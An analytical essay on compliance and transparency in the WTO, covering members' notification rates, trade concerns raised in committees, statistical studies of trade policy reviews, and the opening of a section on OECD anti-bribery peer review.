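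Notifications also differ in who benefits from them. A government that notifies a draft regulation hears objections while the rule is still easy to change, and its own exporters depend on other governments doing the same. A subsidy notification mostly helps others. In April 2026 the committee's chair at the time, Jungsoo Hur of South Korea, appealed to members by arguing that all of them benefit from the collective effort. That is true, but it gives no single government much reason to file, because any member can read the others' notifications without filing its own.

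States may file even awkward notifications when doing so benefits them. In May 2026 India notified the WTO that its rice subsidies had exceeded the limit, Third World Network reported. A 2013 decision by trade ministers in Bali protects developing countries' public food stockpiles from legal challenge when the support behind them exceeds the limits. To qualify, a government must notify the WTO's agriculture committee that it is over its limit or at risk of exceeding it, and must keep its notifications on farm support up to date. India would have risked losing this protection if it had not notified.

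I think most of the gap exists because states gain little from notifying and have too few staff to do it. Neither reason is enough alone, since some rich states don't notify and some very poor ones do. But this is based on comparing patterns, and the two duties differ in too many ways to tell how much each reason contributes.

### What help and pressure have achieved

The secretariat responds mainly with reminders and training. Each year it sends every member a list of the regular notifications due, then reminders of any the member has missed. Since 2023 it has also run a programme on subsidy notifications for developing countries. Officials attend a three-day workshop in Geneva, then draft their country's notification with the secretariat's help through online meetings and written exchanges. They may meet again in person if they produce enough drafts and funding allows.

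In its latest offer, the secretariat invited 33 governments for November 2026, and by the end of October only nine had said they would come. The chair said he was disappointed. The low response suggests that a lack of know-how is not the only obstacle. The nomination rule may have kept some governments away, because each delegation had to nominate four experienced officials for two places, and a ministry too small to write the notification may not have four such people.

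Assistance has coincided with some progress on backlogs in agriculture. In 2024 Rwanda submitted 28 overdue notifications on farm export subsidies, and Haiti submitted 12 on domestic support. Haiti later filed its general subsidy notification for 2025. Rwanda was among the 33 governments that the secretariat invited to the workshop, which means it had not filed. In its report on technical assistance in 2025, the WTO claims further progress on backlogs, but it does not compare governments that received help with similar ones that did not. Governments that accept help may be the ones already determined to file. For subsidies generally, two rounds of the programme, in 2023 and 2024, did not bring the number missing after sixteen months below its 2016 level.

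A simpler procedure may have achieved more than training. The agriculture committee now allows a member to state orally that it has not used export subsidies. By the end of 2024, 11 members had done this for nearly 200 reporting years, an average of about 18 each. All the missing reports were nil reports that the members had not written. The subsidies committee also lets members clear a backlog with less paperwork by accepting documents that cover several periods at once, as the WTO's agenda shows for Uruguay and the Democratic Republic of Congo.

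The WTO cut its regular budget for technical assistance, which includes training, by 73 percent in 2025 amid a cash shortage, and face-to-face activities fell by 26 percent. The subsidies committee now hopes that AI can make notifications easier to prepare, and its chair has announced a webinar on this for early 2027.

Attempts to penalize members for not notifying have failed. The United States put a proposal to ministers in Buenos Aires in December 2017, but it did not win consensus. The United States tried again in November 2018, with the EU, Japan and Taiwan among its co-sponsors, as *Notification and Transparency Issues in the WTO* (2019) recounts. The new proposal's "administrative measures" against members that fell behind included a bar on chairing WTO bodies, a surcharge on the member's budget contribution and, after a longer delay, the label of inactive member. Developing countries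 could ask the secretariat for help.

The African Group, Cuba and India objected that many governments lacked the capacity to comply and that developed countries also fell short of their own transparency obligations. Members have indeed questioned Australia, Canada, the EU and the United States in the agriculture committee about overdue notifications. Baliño reports that neither the early 2019 version nor the July revision led to a consensus. The WTO takes decisions like this by consensus, so the governments that would have faced the penalties could block them.

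In 2020 the United States proposed a milder measure in the subsidies committee. Members would answer written questions about subsidies within 60 days and follow-up questions within 30, and unanswered questions would stay on the agenda. Six years later the chair was still relying on appeals, offers of help and private meetings with delegations. No penalty has ever applied, so the WTO record cannot show whether one would work. Because 93 members have not notified, a missing notification is weak evidence that a particular government is hiding something.

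### What a count of notifications leaves out

A submission rate shows only whether notifications arrived. The WTO's slides treat timeliness, quality and completeness as separate matters, some of which only the members can assess. The Goods Council, which oversees the goods agreements, has begun to address late notifications. The WTO's *Members welcome progress on trade concerns, how to improve notifications* (2025) lists 13 committee reports on the quality and timeliness of notifications that the council considered in November 2025. The WTO's *Goods Council agrees to modernize notification reporting, reviews trade concerns* (2026) reports that a year later the council asked the secretariat for an annual report covering 92 notification requirements, with indicators of timeliness as well as submission rates, though neither measures the quality of what members submit.

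Some notifications count as filed but are of little use to, for example, an exporter looking for a customs form. Under the Trade Facilitation Agreement, many notifications consist largely of links to official websites. The WTO's *Secretariat outreach work on overdue transparency notifications and broken links* (2025) reports that 1,821 of the 4,423 links, or 41 percent, appear to be broken or hard to open, and that a single notification can contain as many as 87 broken links.

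The completeness of notifications is harder to check. For its 2025 monitoring report, the WTO found that outside data sources covered governments' economic support measures more fully than its own record did. Mong and Xiang, of the WTO secretariat, built a database of every subsidy notification for 2021 that contained substantive information. Because it uses only those notifications, it covers only the subsidies that governments chose to list. It also leaves out nil notifications, so a government that wrongly declares that it has no subsidies raises the submission rate but does not appear in the database.

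The accuracy of a notification can be disputed even when a government reports on time. In May 2018 the United States submitted a counter-notification arguing that India's support for wheat and rice far exceeded the limit of 10 percent of the value of production. India had reported support within the limit, using a different method of calculation. The two governments still disagree, and in 2026 India dismissed findings about its farm support as based on disputed data, according to the WTO's *Members discuss agriculture domestic support, impact of El Nino*. The secretariat counts India's notifications as submitted whichever side is right.

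The filing record also contains no evidence that governments changed their subsidies because they had to report them. To show that, a researcher would need to compare a government's spending before and after it began to file with the spending of similar governments that did not file over the same period. Members did abolish farm export subsidies, but through a 2015 ministerial decision that banned them, so a nil report on export subsidies today reflects that ban.

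## What happens when states question each other's measures in WTO committees

Draft regulations are more fully documented than subsidies. Other governments can object to a draft, and the minutes of the WTO's committee on technical barriers to trade record both the objection and the reply. A question or complaint that one member raises in committee about another's measure, short of a formal dispute, is called a specific trade concern. Lachmann (2025), in *Technical Dialogue or Political Statements?*, reports a committee total of more than 61,000 notifications and 886 concerns by late 2025, about one concern for every 70 notifications.

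### From a draft to a dispute

A Chinese rule on insurance companies' information technology went through most of the stages, and its outcome is known. Under the agreement on technical barriers to trade, a government first publishes a notice that it intends to regulate, then notifies the WTO of the draft. Members sent 96 percent of their notifications between 1995 and 2017 under this draft-stage procedure, according to *The Role of WTO Committees through the Lens of Specific Trade Concerns* (Cassehgari Posada, Ganne and Piermartini, 2020). The rest covered urgent measures and rules made by local governments. China notified its insurance rule, though it later said it had done so only to show good will.

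Other members should then have at least 60 days to comment. They send comments to the regulating government's "enquiry point", an office that every member must set up to answer questions about its rules. The government has to discuss the comments and take them into account, but it doesn't have to accept them. Most of this exchange is private, and *Reforming WTO Conflict Management* (Wolfe 2020) notes that only the EU publishes the comments it sends and receives. Between 2005 and 2014 the EU sent 818 comments on other members' notifications and raised 161 concerns in committee. Other members sent 438 comments on EU measures and raised 65 concerns about them. Most objections therefore seem to end at this stage, though the numbers don't show whether the replies satisfied the members that objected.

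An EU measure shows how the private and public stages connect. In December 2018 the EU notified its plan not to renew the approval of chlorothalonil, a fungicide. Six members commented in February 2019. At the committee's March meeting three delegations asked written questions and seven asked oral ones, including four developing countries that had not commented earlier. The EU replied in writing, and members raised the matter again at the next two meetings.

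China's insurance rule had reached the committee by November 2016. A member that wants to raise a concern must put it on the agenda at least 20 days before the meeting, and other members can speak in support. The committee cannot rule on the matter. China replied that questions about where companies store data, and when they may send it abroad, fell outside the agreement. In 2017 the committee temporarily grouped the concern with two others, about banking equipment and information security products. In February 2020 China announced that it had abandoned the insurance rule.

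The minutes do not show whether the questions led China to drop the insurance rule. China kept its much broader Cybersecurity Law, which other members raised 26 times between 2017 and November 2025, so giving up the narrower rule may have been a small concession. The WTO's database does not list the insurance concern as resolved, although the measure is gone.

If China had kept the rule, another member could have started a formal dispute by requesting consultations and, if those failed, a panel to rule on the case. Some concerns do become disputes. Australia's law requiring plain packaging for tobacco appears in the committee's records as a single concern, and five disputes followed from it.

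### Questions about drafts and about adopted rules

Cassehgari Posada and two colleagues, all WTO staff, coded the minutes on 555 concerns that members raised between March 1995 and March 2018. They found that 46 percent were about measures that governments had notified as drafts, 22 percent about measures notified late, and 32 percent about measures never notified.

When a state has not notified a measure, raising it in committee partly serves the same purpose as counter-notification. The United States, for example, raised a Malaysian order that medicines carry hologram stickers, which Malaysia had never notified. Malaysia had already postponed the order twice after American officials and companies approached it directly, but it still planned to start applying it in May 2005.

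These shares don't show how often governments notify their rules, because they cover only measures that drew objections. Governments may be quicker to object when a rule surprises them. Members also had questions about notified measures. Among the concerns that sought information, 42 percent asked for clarification, and most concerns of this kind were about notified measures.

The study's main finding is that questioning a measure while it is still a draft leads to fewer disputes. Of the 289 concerns about drafts, 7 (2 percent) led to a formal dispute, compared with 13 (5 percent) of the 266 about adopted measures. Cassehgari Posada and colleagues explain that officials can adapt a draft more easily than a rule already in force.

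This is plausible, but it rests on only 20 concerns. If three of them had been about drafts instead of adopted measures, the two rates would have been almost equal. Even if the true rates were the same, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in eight. Governments that show their drafts early may also already be more willing to compromise. When a government drops a draft for its own reasons, other members have nothing left to litigate.

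The comparison is also between drafts and adopted rules, which differs slightly from comparing notified and unnotified measures. About 255 of the 555 concerns (46 percent) were about notified drafts, so roughly 34 of the 289 drafts came to the committee's attention in some other way. The numbers are therefore better evidence of the value of asking early than of the effect of the notification duty, although members would hear about few drafts in time without that duty.

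### Legal complaints and requests for clarification

Other researchers coded more than 400 of the committee's concerns to test whether how members phrase a question affects the result. They sorted the concerns by main purpose, separating requests for clarification from complaints that a measure broke the rules. They also counted how often members discussed each concern and how many members took part.

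Complaints of illegality were about 20 percent less likely to be resolved than requests for clarification, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Each additional discussion was associated with a chance of resolution about 2 percent lower, but this result passes only a looser statistical test. The number of members involved made no detectable difference. The researchers concluded that cooperative exchanges work better than confrontational ones, which fits the socialisation account, in which officials respond to argument and dislike lectures.

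But the same pattern would appear if tone had no effect and members used legal arguments in harder cases. A government asks for clarification when it doesn't understand a rule, and alleges a violation when it understands the rule and its exporters stand to lose from it. Suppose, hypothetically, that members raise 200 easy concerns and 200 hard ones, and that 90 percent of the easy ones and 50 percent of the hard ones get resolved regardless of wording.

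| | Requests for clarification | Complaints of illegality |
|---|---|---|
| Easy concerns (90% resolved) | 140 | 60 |
| Hard concerns (50% resolved) | 40 | 160 |
| Resolved in total | 146 of 180 (81%) | 134 of 220 (61%) |

The 20-point gap comes entirely from which cases attract legal language. Repetition is even simpler to explain, because a concern that members settle at the first meeting doesn't come back. A long series of discussions is therefore mostly a sign that the earlier ones failed.

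The researchers' definition of resolution probably widened the gap too. They counted a concern as resolved if the questioned government supplied the information, promised to do so or agreed to continue the discussion bilaterally. They generally counted it as unresolved if that government only justified its measure. A request for information could therefore be resolved with an answer, while an accusation of illegality would naturally draw a defence and tend to count as unresolved. Tone may still matter, but showing this would require similar cases in which members chose their words for reasons unrelated to the difficulty of the concern, such as a delegation's habits.

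### What "resolved" records

Cassehgari Posada and colleagues found a much higher resolution rate by treating a concern as resolved if nobody had raised it for 24 months. By that definition, members resolved 475 of the 535 concerns that never became disputes, or 89 percent, and 82 percent of those within a year. The researchers acknowledge that a member may drop a concern because it no longer seems worth pursuing.

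Lachmann gives examples of how silence can mislead. In November 2022 the United States complained that the EU had not taken its comments on a radio equipment directive into account, and then stopped raising the matter. Two years later the concern would have passed the test. A concern about Indian telecommunications testing was not raised from 2021 until March 2025, when China raised it again.

In July 2025 the Goods Council decided to ask members whether they consider a concern resolved or partially resolved once it has gone two years without discussion. The secretariat records their answers. The first count, in November 2025, listed 28 concerns as resolved and 69 as partially resolved. In nine cases the government whose measure was questioned had not confirmed the status. By May 2026 the total was 108, about half of the relevant concerns, according to Freight News' *Members address current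 trade tensions, transparency at Goods Council meeting* (2026).

The same word therefore covers very different shares of concerns, depending on the body and on who decides.

| Body and date | What counts as resolved | Concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Technical barriers, 1995 to 2018 | Nobody raised it for 24 months | 475 of 535 (89%) |
| Technical barriers, late 2025 | Members reported full or partial resolution | 25 of 886 (3%) |
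| Food safety, animal and plant health, late 2025 | Members reported full or partial resolution | 347 of 619 (56%) |
| Goods Council, May 2026 | Members reported full or partial resolution | 108 (about half) |

The 3 percent for technical barriers is low mainly because members of that committee hardly ever report outcomes, while members of the food safety committee do so regularly. Wolfe suggests that governments may prefer to keep quiet when two of them have settled a concern through a favour on another subject, a deal that could even discriminate against everyone else. A large exporter may also have found a way around the rule and not want its competitors to copy it.

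A report that a concern has been resolved shows only that the members involved are satisfied. The regulating government may have changed its measure, or it may have given an explanation that reassured the other side's exporters. A member can also raise a concern again after reporting it as resolved. The Market Access Committee, which deals with tariffs and import restrictions, has since adopted the same reporting system, as Freight News' *WTO's Market Access Committee adopts a resolution* describes. These lists would be evidence of compliance only if members were also asked what changed in the measure.

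### Do committees change measures or only sort them?

Some measures changed after members questioned them. India repeatedly postponed telecommunications rules that members raised 30 times between 2010 and 2020, and Lachmann thinks the pressure may have helped cause the delays. During a long argument over its chemicals regulation, the EU kept the regulation but added support for small companies and technical assistance for developing countries. A study that Lachmann cites concluded that foreign objections to the regulation affected mostly secondary and technical points, and that the EU's internal process mattered far more.

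Committees may also influence rules they never discuss. Wolfe argues that the prospect of embarrassing questions might encourage officials to draft lawful measures as effectively as the threat of a dispute does. That is possible, but the effect would not show up in committee minutes, so coding the minutes cannot confirm it.

The disputes that did follow are better evidence that committees sort easy disagreements from hard ones. Cassehgari Posada and colleagues looked at all 54 disputes that involved the agreement on technical barriers to trade. Of the 32 that had not gone through the committee, 20 ended at the consultation stage. Of the 22 that had, only 4 ended there, and 15 reached an adopted ruling. One would expect this pattern if members had already settled the easier disagreements in committee. The remaining cases were hard for reasons that discussion could not remove. For example,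 European voters feared asbestos, so the EU had little room to relax its ban. Another group of concerns began with a ban on confectionery and spread to other goods as relations between two governments worsened.

Lachmann reports that 52 of the 220 concerns raised in the WTO's Goods Council, almost a quarter, had become disputes, compared with 20 of 555, or about 4%, in the technical barriers committee. Both bodies work by discussion and cannot impose anything. The council probably has a higher rate largely because it sits above the technical committees and receives more political quarrels.

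A low rate of disputes does not mean members have settled their disagreements. Lachmann identified 47 concerns about digital products in the technical barriers committee up to mid-2025, and none has become a dispute. In many of them, the two sides just repeated earlier statements. Members raised one concern about Chinese information security rules 37 times between 2011 and 2023. Dialogue stalled most often where a government had a strong political commitment to its measure, as China has to its cybersecurity laws and the EU to its AI Act.

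On this evidence, questioning in WTO committees clears up misunderstandings quickly and sometimes leads to a delay, an exemption or clearer wording. There is little sign that it makes a government give up a measure it cares about. Members don't have to answer the questions. In May 2026 the United States complained in the Goods Council that written questions in WTO committees had gone unanswered for years, and another member replied that the United States and the EU had also failed to respond.

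### Committees without an appeal court

Until 2019, a member that refused to change a measure questioned in committee faced the possibility of a binding ruling. Wolfe describes how this could help sympathetic officials in that member's government. They could argue for bringing the measure into line by warning colleagues that a dispute might come next, even if those colleagues disagreed with the foreign critics.

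The Appellate Body, which heard appeals from WTO panels, has not functioned since late 2019 (National Board of Trade Sweden, *The WTO Appellate Body Crisis*) because the United States blocked the appointment of new members. A losing government can still appeal, but nobody can hear the appeal, so the panel's ruling never becomes binding. Trade lawyers call this appealing into the void. In the simple model used earlier for reporting duties, this leaves the chance of exposure unchanged but reduces the loss that follows.

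Some of the threat of a formal dispute remains. The EU, China, Brazil, Canada and a dozen others agreed in 2020 to send appeals to arbitration among themselves, so China and the EU can still obtain a final ruling against each other. The United States and India were not among the founders. *Appeals after the Appellate Body* covers five later disputes, including cases in which governments accepted binding arbitration without having joined that arrangement. Members also keep asking for panels. In May 2026 China requested one over Indian measures on solar cells and information technology goods, according to ABS News Service's *Leading Solar and Electronics Producer China Asks for WTO Panel against India* (2026). A panel can still publish a finding that a government broke the rules, which may embarrass that government even if it appeals to the Appellate Body, which can no longer hear cases.

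WTO members have turned to committees more since appeals stopped. Santana and Dobhal (2024), in *Canary in a coal mine*, counted interventions in the Goods Council and found that members increasingly use its discussions to deal with trade tensions. The food safety committee reviewed a record 71 concerns in November 2025 (Bahamas Trade Info, *SPS transparency group holds first meeting*, 2025). The increase could mean that governments find discussion a useful substitute for litigation, but it could equally mean that they face more trade barriers, or that they keep raising a concern because they have no better option.

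The threat of litigation is only one reason digital concerns have stayed out of court. Lachmann points out that a government may not want a ruling against a measure it might later copy. Several of the most persistent concerns, such as those about China's information security rules, also began long before 2019, while the Appellate Body was still working.

If the threat of litigation made governments give way in committee, they should have made fewer concessions after 2019. Nobody can yet check this properly, because the 555 coded concerns end in March 2018, when a binding ruling was still possible, and the Goods Council began collecting reports of resolution only in 2025. A useful test would compare how often regulating governments changed the text of similar measures after concerns raised before and after 2019. It could also separate governments that accept appeal arbitration from those that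 don't, because the threat of litigation has weakened much less for those that do.

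## Statistical studies of WTO trade policy reviews

WTO committees question one measure at a time, whereas a trade policy review covers all of a member's trade policies. Every member has to undergo these reviews, even if nobody has complained about it. Researchers have looked for effects of the reviews on trade flows, anti-dumping duties and later disputes. They found small effects, most of which have other possible explanations.

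### From questionnaire to published minutes

A review takes about nine months. The secretariat sends the government one or two questionnaires and collects information from official websites, other international organisations and academic work. Its staff then visit the capital to discuss open questions with officials and others. They send a draft report to the government to check. The government also writes its own report, usually a statement of its trade policy aims.

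Zahrnt (2009), in *The WTO's Trade Policy Review Mechanism*, describes the timetable of a review. Members receive both reports at least five weeks before the meeting and send written questions two weeks before it. The meeting takes two half-days, with a day between them so that the government under review can prepare answers to new questions. The government and a discussant from another member open with 15 minutes each, and other speakers get up to seven. The government then has a month to answer any remaining questions. According to the WTO, the minutes, questions and answers become public about six weeks after the meeting.

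In the December 2018 review of the United States, 39 countries and the EU sent more than 1,700 questions, as Edwards reports in *The Trade Policy Review Mechanism at 30*. Ghosh (2008), in *Information gaps, information systems and the WTO's trade policy review mechanism*, found that at most two WTO secretariat staff members wrote each report, while the International Monetary Fund used about ten to review a country like the United States.

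The secretariat therefore fell behind, completing 14 to 20 reviews a year when the original schedule of two, four and six years required many more. Since 1 January 2019 the four largest traders have faced a review every three years, the next 16 every five years and the rest every seven. If the EU and its 27 countries count as one, the WTO's 166 members need about 22 reviews a year under the new cycles, down from about 26 under the old ones. Joint reviews of neighbouring countries reduce the number a little, but the schedule is still tight. The United States is on the three-year cycle, but its last review was in December 2022 and its next will be four years later, on 16 to 18 December 2026, according to *US trade policy review set for December amid key reform debates* (Kanth 2026).

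### Did countries that asked questions export more?

The most thorough statistical study is Kuenzel's *Do Trade Flows Respond to Nudges?* (2019). Kuenzel read the minutes of reviews held since 1989 and recorded which countries raised a concern or question. On average, 22 countries did so in each review, ranging from five for Uganda in 1995 to 56 for the United States in 2014. Kuenzel then tested whether a country that raised a concern sold more to the reviewed country afterwards.

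It uses a gravity regression, the standard method for explaining how much two countries trade. In simplified form, the equation is

log(imports of country m from country x in year t) = β × concern + controls + pair effect + importer-year effect + exporter-year effect + error

The concern variable is 1 if the exporter raised a concern or question before or during the importer's review that year, and 0 otherwise. The controls cover WTO membership, trade agreements, shared currencies and tariff preferences for developing countries. The three "effects" are what economists call fixed effects. The pair effect removes the influence of anything that stays constant between two countries, such as distance. The importer-year effect does the same for anything that changes all of a country's imports in one year, such as a recession, and the exporter-year effect for anything that changes all of a country's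 exports that year. The coefficient β shows whether trade between the two countries was unusually high when the exporter had raised a concern.

The trade data run from 1985 to 2015 at three-year intervals. Kuenzel estimated a log-linear version of the equation, which leaves out pairs that did not trade and has 195,468 observations, and a Poisson version, which keeps them and has 266,651.

| Concern | Log-linear coefficient (standard error) | Poisson coefficient (standard error) |
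|---|---|---|
| Any concern, on average | 0.0222 (0.0149) | 0.0159 (0.0114) |
| From an exporter with an average share of the reviewed country's imports | 0.0254 (0.0148) | 0.0382 (0.0111) |
| From an exporter that recently filed two disputes against the reviewed country | 0.0332 (0.0166) | 0.0204 (0.0119) |
| About agriculture | -0.0252 (0.0245) | -0.0258 (0.0128) |
| About raw materials | -0.0214 (0.0424) | -0.0145 (0.0384) |
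| About chemicals | -0.0006 (0.0386) | 0.0942 (0.0193) |
| About other manufactures | 0.0401 (0.0218) | 0.0255 (0.0138) |

A coefficient of 0.0159 means about 1.6 percent more trade. A coefficient must be at least about twice its standard error to be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level, and about 1.65 times its standard error at the looser 10 percent level.

The average concern had no significant effect by either method. The Poisson estimate is compatible with anything from a 0.6 percent fall to a 3.9 percent rise, so the study rules out a large average effect but not a small one.

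Kuenzel's clearest positive result is that raising a concern increases an exporter's trade less when the exporter supplies a larger share of the reviewed country's imports. A country that buys a large share of its imports from one supplier may keep the price down by restricting them, so it should be slower to respond to that supplier's concerns. In the Poisson version, the effect of a concern is 0.0395 minus 0.1752 times the exporter's share of the reviewed country's imports. For a supplier with an average share, which is under 1 percent, a concern increases trade by about 4 percent. Above a share of 12 percent, the increase is no longer statistically significant.

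The coefficient on a concern more than doubled when Kuenzel added the exporter's share of imports to the regression, but it is hard to know how much of that increase is real. The share is calculated from the same trade flow that the regression is meant to explain, so adding it partly controls for the outcome. Kuenzel reports similar conclusions with the reviewed country's share of world imports, which mostly avoids this problem.

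The evidence that exporters with a record of litigating gain more than others is weak. Exporters that had filed two disputes against the reviewed country in the previous three years gained 2 to 3 percent, which fits the idea that a question has more force when a lawsuit might follow. But in the Poisson version, the estimate is 2.1 percent for these exporters and 1.6 percent for those with no recent disputes, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

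Among the four sectors, only manufactures other than chemicals show a gain by both methods, and it is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level. Concerns about farm trade made no difference in one estimate and were associated with 2.5 percent less trade in the other. Questioners raise agriculture more often than any other sector, with 61 percent of countries that submitted a concern mentioning a farm barrier. Governments are also least willing to give way on agriculture. These results fit what happened in the committees, where discussion seldom persuaded a government to change a measure it cared strongly about.

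Kuenzel also tested whether effects take time. A concern raised one year earlier made no difference, but one raised three years earlier was associated with 3.6 percent more trade in the Poisson version and 7.7 percent more in the log-linear one, both significant. As a check, Kuenzel examined trade three years before a concern, when it could not yet have had an effect, and found a weak association in only one of six versions. The three-year result is probably the best sign in the study that reviews matter, because governments often need years to change a regulation. Still, it is odd that the benefit is absent after one year and substantial after three.

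### Why trade flows are an indirect measure

More trade does not mean that a country is complying better with WTO rules. In New Zealand's 2009 review, Hong Kong pointed out that New Zealand's tariffs were on average 9.1 percentage points below the maximum it had promised, and asked it to narrow the gap because the gap made tariffs less predictable. New Zealand was already keeping its promise. Lowering the maximum would have given exporters more certainty, but actual tariffs would have stayed the same and trade might not have changed.

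The method also misses some successes. Under WTO rules, a member that lowers a tariff for one member generally has to lower it for all. If a question leads to a tariff cut that helps every exporter equally, the importer-year effect absorbs the whole gain and the regression shows no effect. It detects a change only when the country that asked gains more than others, for example because it sells more of the product in question. A private favour to that country would show up clearly in the regression, even though it could break the rule against discrimination.

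Finally, the concern variable does not distinguish a polite question about customs forms from a serious complaint about a steel tariff. A more direct study would follow each criticised measure to the country's next review and record whether the government had changed it. This would take much more work because the questions and answers from a single review often fill hundreds of pages.

### Anti-dumping duties before and after a review

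Edwards studied anti-dumping duties, an outcome closer to government conduct. These are extra tariffs on goods that foreign companies sell abroad at unfairly low prices, and governments have some discretion over when to use them. Anti-dumping duties and similar measures, including the countervailing duties that offset subsidies, made up 46.5 percent of all goods measures in the WTO's monitoring report of late 2025.

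Edwards compared pairs of developing countries, controlling for other influences on anti-dumping and countervailing duties, and found some evidence that governments impose more of these duties in the years after a review. Edwards's explanation in *Changing the TPRM* is that governments hold back as a review approaches and feel freer once it is over, though Edwards describes the deterrent as mild. If so, longer gaps between reviews might lead to more of these duties, and the 2019 reform, which lengthened the gaps, would have done some harm.

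Even if governments do hold back before a review, they may only be postponing duties. Suppose a country would impose two new duties every year, or 12 in a six-year cycle. If it delays the two due in the year before its review until the year after, it imposes none in the first of those years and four in the second, but still 12 over the cycle. To show deterrence, a researcher would need to find fewer duties over the whole cycle.

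Import surges, rather than fear of the review, may also explain the timing. Governments usually impose these duties after a surge in imports and must carry out an investigation first. Kuenzel (2026), in *The Trade Effects of Temporary Trade Barriers Over Their Life Cycle*, used data from 1995 to 2023 and found that imports from the targeted exporters were already unusually high before the investigation began and stayed high during it. Surges would explain Edwards's result only if they tended to follow reviews and the controls missed them. They could follow reviews if a review encouraged a government to cut tariffs, imports rose and domestic producers then demanded protection. In that case the extra duties would be a side effect of a successful review.

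Edwards also goes too far in calling the duties cheating, because WTO rules allow them when a government can justify them. A better measure of compliance would be the number of duties that broke the rules.

The 2019 schedule change could be used to test the deterrence reading. If Edwards is right, countries whose cycle went from six years to seven should have imposed more duties per year since then than their earlier record would predict. World totals cannot settle this because G20 economies opened more than 94 percent of the investigations in the period covered by the WTO's late 2025 report. Members opened 32.3 investigations a month in that period, fewer than in 2020 or 2024. The pandemic and the recent tariff conflicts would also make it hard to compare the years before and after 2019.

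### Disputes over policies already reviewed

Ghosh instead started with formal disputes and checked whether an earlier review had covered the disputed policy. The study, which led to a journal article in 2010, looked at 172 pairs of complainant and respondent, in which the complainants were developing countries, former communist economies and newly industrialised countries.

In 53 percent of the pairs, the secretariat's report on the respondent had mentioned or analysed the disputed policy before the dispute began. The next report after a dispute began mentioned or analysed the policy 80 percent of the time, though often only in a footnote. So the secretariat identified many contentious policies early, with very few staff.

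The 53 percent is a less clear measure of the influence of reviews. Ghosh's sample leaves out any policy that a government dropped because of a review, since no dispute followed. The figure also needs a comparison with policies that never led to a dispute, because a report that describes almost everything a government does will mention many contentious policies without singling them out.

Before the dispute, only a quarter of complainants had sent advance questions about the disputed policy when the respondent came up for review, while other members had asked about it in 60 percent of cases. After the dispute began, fewer than 20 percent of complainants sent such questions. A government planning a legal case may prefer not to reveal its arguments, but many of these complainants probably lacked the staff to study other countries' policies. In reviews from 1995 to mid-2007, a least-developed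 country had a 2 percent chance of asking a question or raising a point.

Participation has since widened. Karlas and Parízek (2018), in *Peer-reviewing in the World Trade Organization*, examined the 95 reviews held from 2009 to 2014 and counted 1,872 sets of written questions and 2,910 statements. China, Brazil and India were almost as active as the EU and the United States. Countries with larger markets, and those that belonged to more international organisations, were more active. But more questions do not necessarily put more pressure on a government, and Ghosh notes that the WTO has no systematic procedure for following up a review. A government can answer every question and face much the same ones several years later.

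### Are the reviews uncritical by design?

Zahrnt, writing for the Brussels think tank ECIPE, argued that the reviews have "no discernible effect" on trade policy. The reports are hard to read and avoid criticism. They describe trade barriers at length but rarely calculate what those barriers cost or who pays. Zahrnt also found that press coverage had become less frequent since the first reviews of 1989 to 1991, and that the reports seemed to have become milder.

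This is a judgement about the quality of the reports, supported by press coverage, interviews and earlier evaluations. Zahrnt did not compare trade policies before and after reviews, so the paper cannot show that reviews had no effect. Kuenzel's results a decade later are closer to a test of this. They fit Zahrnt's view for the average concern, but not entirely for every kind of concern.

The usual reply is that governments designed the reviews to provide information, not to enforce rules. Ghosh's history of the negotiations supports this view. In 1985 a group of eminent persons proposed that the secretariat act as a watchdog but not a judge. Many developing countries feared that reviews would become a new way to pressure them, and India insisted on their behalf that reviews produce no binding conclusions or recommendations. They might not have agreed to a stricter procedure. Edwards adds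 that the secretariat is willing to record the failings of powerful members. Its 2018 report on the United States, for example, listed the disputes that other countries had brought over American trade measures.

I think this reply is only half right. The treaty says that reviews are not a basis for enforcement, but also that their purpose is to contribute to "improved adherence" to WTO rules, so it is fair to ask whether they do. Zahrnt also proposed changes that would need no new powers, such as using the same questions for every country, showing which industries gain and lose from protection, and holding a debate in the country under review.

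Trade policy reviews can change policy only if people use the information in them, and there is little sign that many do. Edwards looked at China's reviews between 2006 and 2016 and found hardly any references to them in the US Congress or in the media, even though Chinese trade policy was a major subject in American politics during that decade. This is evidence against the reviews working through public pressure from abroad, although they could still influence Chinese ministries without publicity. Ghosh found that trade negotiators seldom relied on the reports either. One senior WTO official who had been involved in the early reviews told Ghosh that they made government agencies coordinate when they would not otherwise have communicated, which is a modest benefit.

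Most of this evidence is old. Ghosh's data on participation end in 2007 and Kuenzel's trade data in 2015, and little statistical work on the reviews seems to have appeared since Edwards's 2020 article. Nobody has yet measured the effect of the longer review cycles, or whether members' questions became less effective after the Appellate Body stopped working. WTO members appraise the reviews every five years, but Edwards describes these appraisals as largely a formality and has called for an in-depth assessment by staff, like those the IMF carries out on its own procedures.

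## How OECD peer review works and what its participants say of it

The OECD's reviews of foreign bribery end with written recommendations, and the reviewers later return to ask what the government did about them. Questions raised in WTO trade policy reviews get no such follow-up. The campaign group Transparency International has called the OECD system the "gold standard" of monitoring. Jongen chose to study it because if peer review struggles there, it will probably struggle in bodies with weaker procedures.

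The Working Group on Bribery runs the reviews. Its members are officials, many of them prosecutors or justice ministry lawyers, from the 46 parties to the 1997 Anti-Bribery Convention. The parties are the 38 OECD countries and eight others, including Argentina, Brazil and Russia. The convention requires them to make foreign bribery a crime and, under Article 12, to cooperate in monitoring one another. No party can opt out of a review.

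### From the statute book to the courts

Reviews come in four phases, and a state moves on only when it has dealt adequately with the recommendations from the phase before.

| Phase | What the reviewers examine | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whether the country's law meets the convention | The government's answers to a questionnaire |
| 2 | Whether the country applies the law | Questionnaire and a visit of about a week |
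| 3 | Investigations and prosecutions, and what remains undone from Phase 2 | Questionnaire and a shorter review with a visit |
| 4 (since 2016) | Enforcement, problems particular to the country, and what remains undone from Phase 3 | Questionnaire and a visit |

Experts from two other parties serve as lead examiners, with support from the OECD secretariat. On the visit they meet officials, companies, journalists and campaign groups, and in some countries also prosecutors, members of parliament and academics, according to the OECD's (2022) annual report on the Working Group. The visits matter because a questionnaire gives only the government's own account. Denler (2022), in *The OECD Anti-Bribery Convention's Necessary Dual Commitments*, points out that Phase 1 relies entirely on questionnaire answers and that every party has passed it.

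The examiners' draft then goes to a closed meeting of the whole Working Group in Paris. According to the OECD's *Working Group on Bribery*, the group adopts its monitoring reports by "consensus minus one", so the reviewed country cannot veto the findings. Any other member, including an ally of that country, could in principle still object. The OECD publishes every report with a press release. One delegate told Jongen that delegates sometimes spend longer negotiating the wording of the press release than that of the report.

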